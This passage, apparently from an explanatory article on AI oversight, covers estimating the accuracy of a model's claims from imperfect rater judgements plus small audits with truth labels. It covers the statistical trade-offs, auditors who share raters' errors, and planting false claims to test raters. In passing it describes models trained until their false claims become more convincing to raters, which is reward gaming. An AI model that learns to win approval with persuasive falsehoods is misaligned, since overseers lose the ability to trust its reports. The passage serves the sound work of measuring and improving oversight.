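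Unlike the earlier correction, this method doesn't assume that old error rates still hold. If the audit is a random sample of the current answers and its truth labels are right, poor ratings make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The table shows how many truth labels an overseer would need to match this method's precision with an audit alone, assuming 70% of claims are true and ratings are plentiful.

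| Raters | *a* | *b* | 200 truth labels plus ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original example | 85% | 30% | 283 labels |
| After training has made false claims more convincing | 85% | 60% | 216 labels |
| Nearly perfect | 98% | 5% | about 1,500 labels |

With ordinary raters, the saving is modest. With the persuasive false claims in the second row, keeping *λ* at 1 would make the estimate less precise than ignoring the ratings. Prediction-powered inference helps most when the ratings are already good, but the overseer needs the audit to find out whether they are.

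Small audits also can't detect small improvements. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment raised peak accuracy by about two points, and measuring accuracy to within two points takes around 2,000 truth labels. Without known answers, it would have been hard to tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

### When nobody can supply the truth

An audit is reliable only if its truth labels are accurate. Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers on single sentences, such as one stating that certain elements act as fertilisers for algae. The researchers expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI systems take on more difficult questions. Specialists in the *DeepFact* study already struggled with difficult research claims.

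Mistakes that auditors share with raters are especially harmful. Suppose raters approve 90 of 300 false claims, and the same misleading sources convince the auditors that 45 of those 90 are true. The auditors would then count only 255 false claims, 45 of them wrongly approved, and estimate *b* as 18% instead of 30%. Collecting more labels from the same auditors would only make the overseer more confident in the wrong figure. Auditors who use different sources or have direct access to original data are less likely to repeat the raters' mistakes.

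The overseer can check some claims later, such as forecasts or claims about the results of an experiment that is still running. For others, the overseer can test raters on similar questions with known answers or mix deliberately false claims into their work. But the raters' error rates on these tests may not carry over to the claims the overseer can't check. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because they could check the answers, and they leave open whether a critic would help as much where answers are harder to verify. Planted false claims may also be much easier to spot than false claims from a model that has learned what raters approve.
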